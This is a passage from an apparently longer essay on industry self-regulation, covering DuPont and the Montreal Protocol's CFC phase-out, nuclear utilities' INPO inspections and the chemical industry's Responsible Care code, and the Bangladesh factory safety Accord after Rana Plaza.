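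South Korea had good reason to stay out of the treaty. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have supplied itself before long. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, Korea joined in February 1992. It did so partly to avoid a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, which the treaty's members dropped in 1993 because detecting the traces would have cost far more than it was worth.

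Despite the threat, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China made it clear that they wanted money first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $240 million for 1991 to 1993. In the example, a payment that lowers the cost of joining from 3 to 1 lowers the tipping point from 60% to 20%. Membership rose quickly after the fund was agreed, though the OECD does not think anyone can separate the effect of the money from that of the trade rules.

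Countries often hesitate to carry out trade threats because refusing trade hurts both sides. The members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to carry out theirs, because the production they had given up might otherwise move to non-members. The import and export bans took effect on schedule, but most of the countries that mattered had joined or were about to, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that the members never had to impose the restrictions. When Russia later threatened to break its obligations, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and according to Barrett the hint was enough to dissuade it.

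Smugglers were harder to deter, and illegal trade in CFCs had become a serious problem by 1997, when the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports.

### Twenty days in March

DuPont had supported the Protocol, but it still said the science justified limiting CFCs, not reducing them immediately. It wanted 20 to 30 years to switch. In February 1988 three senators asked it to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The campaign paper *Du Pont* quotes the letter.

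In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. Glas, the head of its Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company aimed to finish by the turn of the century. DuPont scientist Mac McFarland had been the only panel member from industry, so somebody at the company may have known what the panel would report when Heckert signed his letter.

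The announcement was less costly than it looked. The Protocol already required DuPont's American and European competitors to cut production by half, and a court had ordered the EPA to issue final American rules by August 1, the Climate Institute (1988) reported that spring. One DuPont vice-president urged colleagues to move quickly because another producer might announce first and take the credit. But DuPont could not be sure of winning the race to develop substitutes. Those for the most important uses were still at least five years away, and companies in Japan and elsewhere were rushing to develop their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

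### Science, money or the threat of a law

DuPont said it had followed the science, and an official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. That may be true of March 1988, when the company changed course within days of new evidence, but it does not explain well what the company did in 1986. Benedick (2005), who negotiated the treaty for the United States, recalled that thirty years of measurements had not yet shown any statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. DuPont's scientists found in June 1986 that CFC use was growing again and that continued growth would eventually cause significant losses. This gave the company a reason to ask for a freeze on production, as it did, but not to abandon the business.

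Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had in effect chosen the substitutes in 1986, because they promised better profits, and that the 1988 announcement only brought the date forward. Their account helps explain DuPont's interest in a worldwide rule, but commercial advantage alone does not explain the timing. In 1980 DuPont already knew of several alternatives and was making little money from CFCs, yet it dropped its research on substitutes and lobbied against further rules.

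By 1986 the government was much more likely to act. DuPont manager Joe Steed, who reviewed the science that summer, and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. Most likely, the ozone hole made some kind of law probable, and DuPont then saw it could do much better under a worldwide limit than under an American one. Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention it. If this is right, DuPont wanted the phase-out only after pressure gave it a reason to, unlike the potters, who seem to have privately wanted limits on child labour before the pressure came.

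The new business disappointed DuPont in some ways. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall that producers made as CFCs grew scarce. In 1989 DuPont expected two families of related chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs, to replace 39% of CFC use by 2000, but four years later it expected 26%.

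The phase-out benefited the public. American consumption of CFCs and halons, which are related fire-fighting chemicals, fell from 364,000 tons in 1986 to effectively nothing in 1994, though China's nearly doubled under the treaty's extra allowance for developing countries. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that the rate of skin cancer would have quadrupled by 2100 without any limits and doubled under the original 1987 treaty. Under the stricter 1992 version, it would peak about 10% higher around 2060. Much of the benefit therefore came from cuts well beyond the limit DuPont had first supported. DuPont did back some of these cuts, and in 1991 it encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable and moved its own end date for CFCs to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

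### The next chemicals

HCFCs still destroy some ozone, though at most about a ninth as much as the worst CFCs. In 1990 DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. It argued against proposals to ban many of them, but Congress still limited them. A company that had simply become more cautious about ozone might have welcomed those limits, though DuPont had a reasonable argument that customers would keep using CFCs for longer if they had no HCFCs to switch to.

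HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont supported phasing them out about twenty years after it had backed the CFC phase-out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Few companies can make a new chemical at first, and limits on supply raise the price of an old one as it is phased out. DuPont's record fits this description. It opposed limits on CFCs when it had no replacement ready, opposed limits on HCFCs when it was about to sell them, and supported limits on a product once it could expect to profit from the next.

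In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment. Congress followed in December 2020 with the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85% cut in American production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. The Act limits companies to 60% of the baseline from 2024 to 2028 and to 30% from 2029. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants business in 2015, and its competitor Honeywell supported the law, and both sold newer refrigerants that would replace HFCs. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022. Starting in 2033, the amendment also bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined it.

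## Nuclear and chemical industry self-regulation after disasters

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Five years later a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Both accidents hurt companies that had played no part in them. Companies in both industries responded by promising to police one another, whereas DuPont had wanted a treaty to bind its competitors. American nuclear utilities founded an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and American chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. INPO became a model for other industries, but the members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out.

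### A shared reputation

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that, in industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little to improve its own reputation while careless ones were still operating. Nuclear utilities were in a similar position, since another meltdown might have turned the public against every plant in the country. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the main study of how the utilities responded.

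A shared reputation gives companies a reason to make a joint promise, but also a reason to break it. Suppose there are ten equal companies, and each can spend 3 on safety. Each company's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 10 in total, or 1 to each company. If all ten spend the money, each comes out 7 ahead. But a company that signs the pledge and quietly spends nothing comes out 9 ahead, because the other nine still spend. Such a free rider is harder to spot than a company that never signed. A penalty of more than 2 would make it spend its share. A very large company might not need a penalty, because if it received 4 of the 10, it would spend the 3 whatever the others did.

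### How INPO inspects a plant

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island said the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. They pay for it according to how many reactors they own, and most of its directors are their chief executives. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO then worked and wanted oil companies to set up something similar.

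A team of about twenty people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. Most of the team came from within the industry, unlike the embedded evaluators at some AI labs. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing their report and going through it with INPO's president. They watched operators respond to exercises in a simulator and, where possible, watched the reactor start up or shut down. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to concentrate on ticking boxes. After the inspection, the plant had to state in writing what it would do about each problem.

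INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said that this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies might then offer to lend staff to the struggling plant.

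The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which could see the grades and charged less to insure plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO, which none had ever done, would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

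The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out its own inspections and could shut down a plant. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it met with the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants. Secrecy probably makes operators more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded inspectorate can be impartial.

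### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", met him privately, sent another team and wrote again. In October 1986 the grade improved to 4. Pate described these events in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, which the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC.

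In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to help make its operators more professional. The engineers tried to get the company's managers to deal with the operators' behaviour and, when that failed, went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. People who had worked there later described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

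Reports of sleeping operators prompted the shutdown, according to Pate's chronology and *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), an NRC staff paper, although the Deepwater Horizon commission attributed it to INPO's concerns. INPO had warned the company for 27 months without getting it to solve the problem. The insurance link had not solved it either, although the company had authorised INPO to send NEIL its reports on the plant since November 1984. The NRC had also been slow. It criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive that November, but it closed the plant only after the engineers complained.

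INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. An industry panel it had assembled objected that the company was blaming the operators and sparing its executives. In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

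The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine that was the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). Nearly all of the cost therefore came from losing the use of the plant, and INPO had no legal power to order a shutdown. Peach Bottom had received a grade of 5 in 1985 and kept running, though by the time of the Deepwater Horizon inquiry that grade was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

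American nuclear plants became safer after 1979. They had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by one measure of radiation safety they improved sixfold compared with the 1980s. Rees gives much of the credit to self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But INPO inspected all the utilities, so researchers could not compare them with utilities outside the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting the plants, and operators were gaining experience. INPO's good reputation therefore rests mostly on case histories and is harder to test than the bad reputation of Responsible Care.

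### A code without inspectors

Responsible Care started in Canada in 1985. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, ratified it in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 member companies produced most of the industry's output.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products. They listed more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

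Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association did not require outside checks. Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Expulsion might not have hurt much anyway, since companies outside a trade association still benefit from its lobbying, as Jennifer Nash notes.

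The association hoped that embarrassment would work instead, and held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could press the laggards. INPO also relied on embarrassment, but nuclear chief executives were reacting to grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant, while chemical executives had only the forms their colleagues had signed.

### What members did about pollution

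King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. American plants must report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they were, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release. They could then see whether a company's plants were dirtier or cleaner than expected and whether this changed from year to year.

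Large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were companies that polluted heavily for their size and type. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, which is small compared with ordinary yearly swings of about 0.4. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which in effect compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, so this test relied on little data. Neither test found evidence that membership helped companies improve.

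Meanwhile the industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme turned critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If companies that expected trouble cutting their pollution were more likely to join, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some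 of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although conditions in Louisiana did not prompt the decision.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" estimates that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. The estimate uses data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. These plants were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions.

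The method assumes that events in New Jersey affect Dow's Louisiana plants only through its membership in Responsible Care. If Dow neglected those plants to fund the clean-up in New Jersey, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no clear average effect in most of their tests, and increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee in a few.

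Membership in a common industry code could plausibly worsen pollution by making it easier to get away with. King and Lenox argue that the code works as a "smoke screen", because companies that sign it look alike to outsiders. A dirty company that joins can point to its membership when critics or courts ask whether it has been careless, so it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

Members do seem to have had fewer accidents, however. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Companies may have worked hardest to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm the people living nearby.

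### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox presented further research that year, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

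The published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Members had three years' notice of the certification requirement, so some may have improved before the audits began, which would hide part of any benefit.

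More likely, the auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard did not specify how far emissions had to fall, so a company with an excellent procedure for pursuing modest goals could pass.

Certification may work better outside Responsible Care. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) found that plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than other plants, though King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies usually choose to adopt ISO 14001, while Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including those that had joined for protection.

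### Keeping the law away

Michael Givel, who studied the association's confidential documents, argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the government sets a standard under pressure from both citizens and companies.

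Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that organising to get it would cost 4. If the companies do nothing, citizens organise and end up with 6. If the companies voluntarily do enough to give the public 7, a law would add only 3, so citizens don't organise. The public is better off with 7 than with 6, even though the voluntary measures are weaker than the law, because it avoids the cost of a political fight. The companies also gain if the voluntary measures cost them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

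How much the companies do depends on how seriously citizens threaten them. If organising cost 9, a voluntary effort worth slightly more than 1 would prevent a campaign. If it cost more than 10, the companies would have no reason to do anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on American toxic releases, which fell faster where more people belonged to conservation groups.

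The good result requires citizens to know what the companies have done. If they believe a programme is worth 7 when it is really worth 1, they still don't organise, and they end up with 1 instead of the 6 that organising would have brought them. The early version of Responsible Care, in which companies assessed their own compliance, could easily lead to this mistake.

The public can also lose if the threat fades. People are easy to organise after a disaster because they are angry. Suppose the cost of organising them rises from 4 to 9 as they lose interest. The companies can then cut their effort from 7 to just over 1 without provoking a campaign, whereas a law passed after the disaster would probably have stayed in force.

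Self-regulation can go badly, as it did with coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. After political opposition blocked regulation, utilities relied on a voluntary plan for managing the ash, and the EPA reduced its involvement. In 2008 a dam holding ash in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission. The voluntary plan had helped remove the pressure for a law, though a law might not have prevented the failure.

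Companies can also free ride on self-regulation meant to prevent new laws. If an industry avoids a law, every company in it benefits, including those that did nothing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that the costs of failure also often fall on the whole industry rather than on the companies that caused it. Chemical industry regulation grew between 1988 and 2002, which suggests that Responsible Care at most delayed it.

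### Other voluntary programmes

Responsible Care's poor results are fairly typical. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants did not improve more than non-participants. Programmes in which companies monitored themselves did especially badly. Borck and Coglianese (2009) reviewed the research without combining its numbers and found mixed results, with modest gains at best.

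Researchers disagree about whether the EPA's 33/50 Program worked. The programme, which ended in 1995, asked companies to voluntarily reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that it reduced releases, but later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and by Vidovic and Khanna found that it did not. Comparisons of members with non-members can miss a programme's effect if members teach non-members how to pollute less, because both groups then improve.

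Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

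These results support the idea that self-regulation needs a regulator's backing, but they also suggest that the regulator should monitor every company rather than extract promises from those already in trouble. An industry with a shared reputation most needs promises from the troubled companies, but they are the least likely to keep them. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian study of Responsible Care, suggested that the majority's voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on coercing the minority of free riders.

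### Did the utilities have it easy?

INPO may have succeeded because its members hardly competed. In the 1980s an American electric utility usually had a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices. A utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, so it did not face the temptation in the first two-firm table, where a company earned 4 by going fast alone. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success to weak competition, the small number of companies, and the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

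Competition tempts companies to cut corners, and it also makes peer inspection difficult. When the Deepwater Horizon commission considered an oil industry version of INPO, it warned that companies might not want to reveal their technology to one another. They would also want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

Weak competition cannot fully explain the utilities' cooperation, because they also had monopolies before Three Mile Island and cooperated very little. Industry officials told Rees that each utility was then an "island unto itself". The accident changed this by showing utilities how much one company's mistake could harm the rest.

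A more serious problem is that Peach Bottom was not really a case of cheating. Philadelphia Electric gained no advantage by letting its operators sleep, and it lost $250 million when the NRC found out. Its managers were defensive and inattentive, and colleagues from other utilities are well placed to correct such failings. A chemical company, by contrast, saved money by neglecting its pollution controls. INPO's record therefore provides little evidence about whether peer inspection can restrain a company that profits from breaking its promise.

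A better test came after several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to earn their revenue in the market. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared these reactors with those that stayed in the old system and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved by some measures. INPO has also survived. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

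This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because competition affects nuclear plants in an unusual way. Reactors are expensive to build and cheap to run, so their owners make money by keeping them running and lose a lot of money when a breakdown or an order shuts them down. Much of what makes a reactor reliable also makes it safe, so the new owners had a commercial reason to do much of what INPO asked.

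## The Bangladesh factory safety agreement

Unlike the nuclear utilities of the 1980s, clothing brands compete hard on price, and they mostly buy from factories they don't own. In 2012 two companies signed a plan to make factories in Bangladesh safer, but it needed two more signatories to take effect, and no one else joined. In April 2013 a building full of garment workers collapsed, and within a month more than forty companies signed a legally binding agreement on similar terms. Unions later used the agreement to take two of the signatories to arbitration.

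### Waiting for four brands

In December 2010 a fire at the That's It Sportswear factory killed 29 workers. The factory made clothes for Gap, for PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and for several other American companies. Four months later a dozen large retailers and fashion companies met unions and campaigners in Dhaka to discuss a contract that would require the companies to report fire hazards publicly and pay factories enough to afford repairs. On the second day Walmart's representative objected to the cost, and the meeting ended without any company agreeing to the contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Major retailers failed to agree on fire safety* (2012). Bloomberg News' *Wal-Mart Nixed Paying Bangladesh Suppliers to Fight Fire* (2012) quotes the minutes, in which Walmart and Gap argued that 4,500 factories were involved and that it was "not financially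 feasible for the brands to make such investments".

PVH signed a version of the plan in March 2012 and promised $1 million when ABC News was about to broadcast a report on the fire (The World, *Tommy Hilfiger caves on factory labor conditions ahead of ABC report*, 2012). Labour groups had called PVH one of the least receptive companies, according to ABC's own account in *Workers Die at Factories Used by Tommy Hilfiger* (East Idaho News). PVH's signature is therefore poor evidence that it had privately wanted the plan. The German retailer Tchibo joined in September, saying it saw "the need to join forces".

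The plan was a conditional pledge, a promise that takes effect only if enough rivals make it too. Under the *Joint Memorandum of Understanding on Fire and Building Safety* (2012), the programme would start once at least four "well-known" international brands and retailers had signed. This condition protected PVH from paying for safety while its rivals paid nothing. It also made signing cheap, because PVH would not have to pay for the programme until the others joined. AI labs later wrote similar conditions into their safety frameworks.

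Signing would also have cost a third company little, since its signature would not have started the programme. No third company signed, even after a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory killed 112 workers in November 2012. Gap had helped to draft the text but had withdrawn in October. Scott Nova, head of the Worker Rights Consortium, a campaign group that took part in the talks, told Bloomberg News that Gap objected to higher prices, to naming its factories and to making the terms enforceable. Gap instead announced its own plan, with up to $20 million in capital for suppliers' repairs, so it was apparently willing to spend money but not to make a commitment that others could enforce.

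### One factory, five brands

Several brands often buy from the same factory, which makes it hard for any one brand to make it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five brands each buy a fifth of a factory's output. The factory makes $200,000 in profit from each brand and needs $500,000 of repairs. If one brand pays for all the repairs, its four rivals get their clothes from a safe factory at the old price. If that brand threatens to leave instead, the factory would rather lose $200,000 than spend $500,000. But if three brands threaten to leave together, the factory stands to lose $600,000, so it does the repairs. If all five brands split the bill equally, each pays $100,000.

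Paying more also puts a brand at a disadvantage in shops, because customers can compare the prices of shirts but can't see which were made in factories with better fire exits.

A brand can protect itself by quietly leaving a dangerous factory, but this does little for the workers. A fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory killed 21 people in February 2010. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, reports that some buyers said afterwards they had already found hazards there and stopped ordering. They had not told the authorities or other buyers, and the factory had stayed open.

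### Forty signatures in a month

Rana Plaza, a building that housed five garment factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. On May 5 the unions and campaign groups issued a new version of the 2012 plan, called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and gave companies ten days to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed on May 13. Almost forty others followed within hours or days, and 67 companies had signed by July 4. By July 2015 there were 220 signatories, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history on the website of the International Accord, which now runs the programme.

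The companies won some concessions, such as no longer having to move orders from a failing factory to another one in Bangladesh and having more choice in how to help pay for repairs. But the term grew from two years to five, at the companies' own request, and binding arbitration stayed. Joining had not become much cheaper, so the main change was probably that refusing had become more embarrassing.

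H&M's signature may also have reassured companies that feared acting alone. But companies with only that worry could have avoided acting alone by joining the 2012 plan, which had been available for a year. For some of them, four signatories may have been too few to remove the disadvantage of paying more, since Bangladesh supplied hundreds of foreign buyers. Gap's objections, however, suggest that others disliked the terms themselves.

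### What the signatories promised

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave unions and companies three seats each on its governing committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. It could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports except in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. Each report had to be made public within six weeks. The committee also had to publish a list of factories, so outsiders could see if a factory was behind on its repairs, but it kept secret which brands bought from each factory.

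Signatories had to make their suppliers meet fixed deadlines for the repairs the inspector ordered. A supplier that refused to take part would receive a notice, then a warning, and then lose the orders of every signatory it supplied. In the example above, this raises the factory's possible loss from $200,000 to as much as $1 million. To reassure factories that did comply, the companies promised to keep up orders from their main suppliers for at least two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable.

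Each company helped pay for inspections and training in proportion to how much it produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Its duty to help with repairs was much vaguer. It had to negotiate terms that made the repairs "financially feasible" for the factory, whether through prices, loans, joint investment, outside grants or direct payment.

If a union thought a company had broken its promise, the committee would decide the dispute first. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the company's home country. At least on paper, this made the pledge a commitment device.

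### The unions bring two cases

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the Accord, began one arbitration in July 2016 and another that October. They accused two fashion brands of not making suppliers finish repairs on time and not agreeing to terms that would let suppliers afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear both cases. One brand settled that December and the other in January, two months before a planned hearing in The Hague. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that both brands had met their obligations by June 2018.

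The brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). The second settlement covered more than 150 factories, and the two settlements together covered well over 200. Even split among just 150 factories, the money would have come to only about $15,000 each.

The cases showed that unions could hold a company to a private promise, which nobody could have done with the members of Responsible Care. But they did not penalize breaking the promise very heavily. The money went towards repairs that the brands were already supposed to make affordable, so a brand that delayed may have paid little more than one that kept its word. The arbitrators also kept both brands' names secret, which spared them the embarrassment that had helped bring companies into the Accord. And the unions relied on a law firm that IndustriALL says worked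 for free. A union that had to pay its lawyers might not have sued over sums like these.

### The Alliance

Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord. By the end of May 2013 they were negotiating separate standards with other American companies, and labour advocates expected the result to be non-binding, according to IPS's *Walmart, Gap Seek Separate Safety Standards for Bangladesh Factories* (2013). International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards* reports that their scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, had 29 members. IndustriALL's *Walmart/Gap Bangladesh safety plan* called it "a pale imitation" of the Accord in commitment and openness. IndustriALL was defending its own agreement, but its criticism had some basis, because unions were not parties to the Alliance and so could not take its members to arbitration.

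The Alliance's factories had still completed 90% of the work in their repair plans when it closed in 2018, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Large buyers could evidently get factories repaired without giving unions a right to sue. It is less clear whether they would have tried as hard if reporters and campaigners had not been able to compare the Alliance with the Accord.

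The figures for the Accord's factories are more detailed and cover a longer period. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, took over the inspections in 2020. By June 30, 2026, its inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and confirmed that 81% had been fixed, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The 81% figure does not show that the Alliance did better, because the count includes 60,413 hazards that inspectors found after their first visit, and the method changed in January 2026.

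An average also hides low rates of confirmed repair for some of the most dangerous faults. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for 92% of electrical hazards, but only 55% of hazards involving fire alarms and 52% involving sprinklers and other fire-extinguishing systems. They had confirmed repairs for only 13% of boiler faults, though factories said they had fixed 73%, and regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025. Of 641 boilers with critical faults, 51% had been repaired and the rest were shut down, some permanently.

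### Wages and working conditions

Safer buildings could still leave workers worse off if factories recovered the cost through lower pay. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, studied this using six rounds of Bangladesh's Labor Force Survey from before and after the 2013 collapse. Because pay was changing across the whole economy, they compared the garment industry with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other industries chosen to resemble it before the collapse. Any gap that opened between the two afterwards is their estimate of the reforms' effect.

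Working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but later fell, and so did their chance of having a formal contract. An introduction to Bossavie and colleagues' column on the blog Naked Capitalism suggests that this happened because a factory under price pressure can cut wages more easily than the cost of energy or materials.

This is plausible, but the study cannot show that the Accord caused the fall. The government also raised the minimum wage after the collapse, and retailers became more reluctant to let suppliers pass work to smaller factories. Bossavie and colleagues measured the combined effect of all these changes. The Accord regulated buildings, not pay, which is still in dispute. Lawler (2026) reported in *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* that the Clean Clothes Campaign asked brands in November 2026 to support Bangladeshi workers after protests over the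 minimum wage.

### Who paid and who was left out

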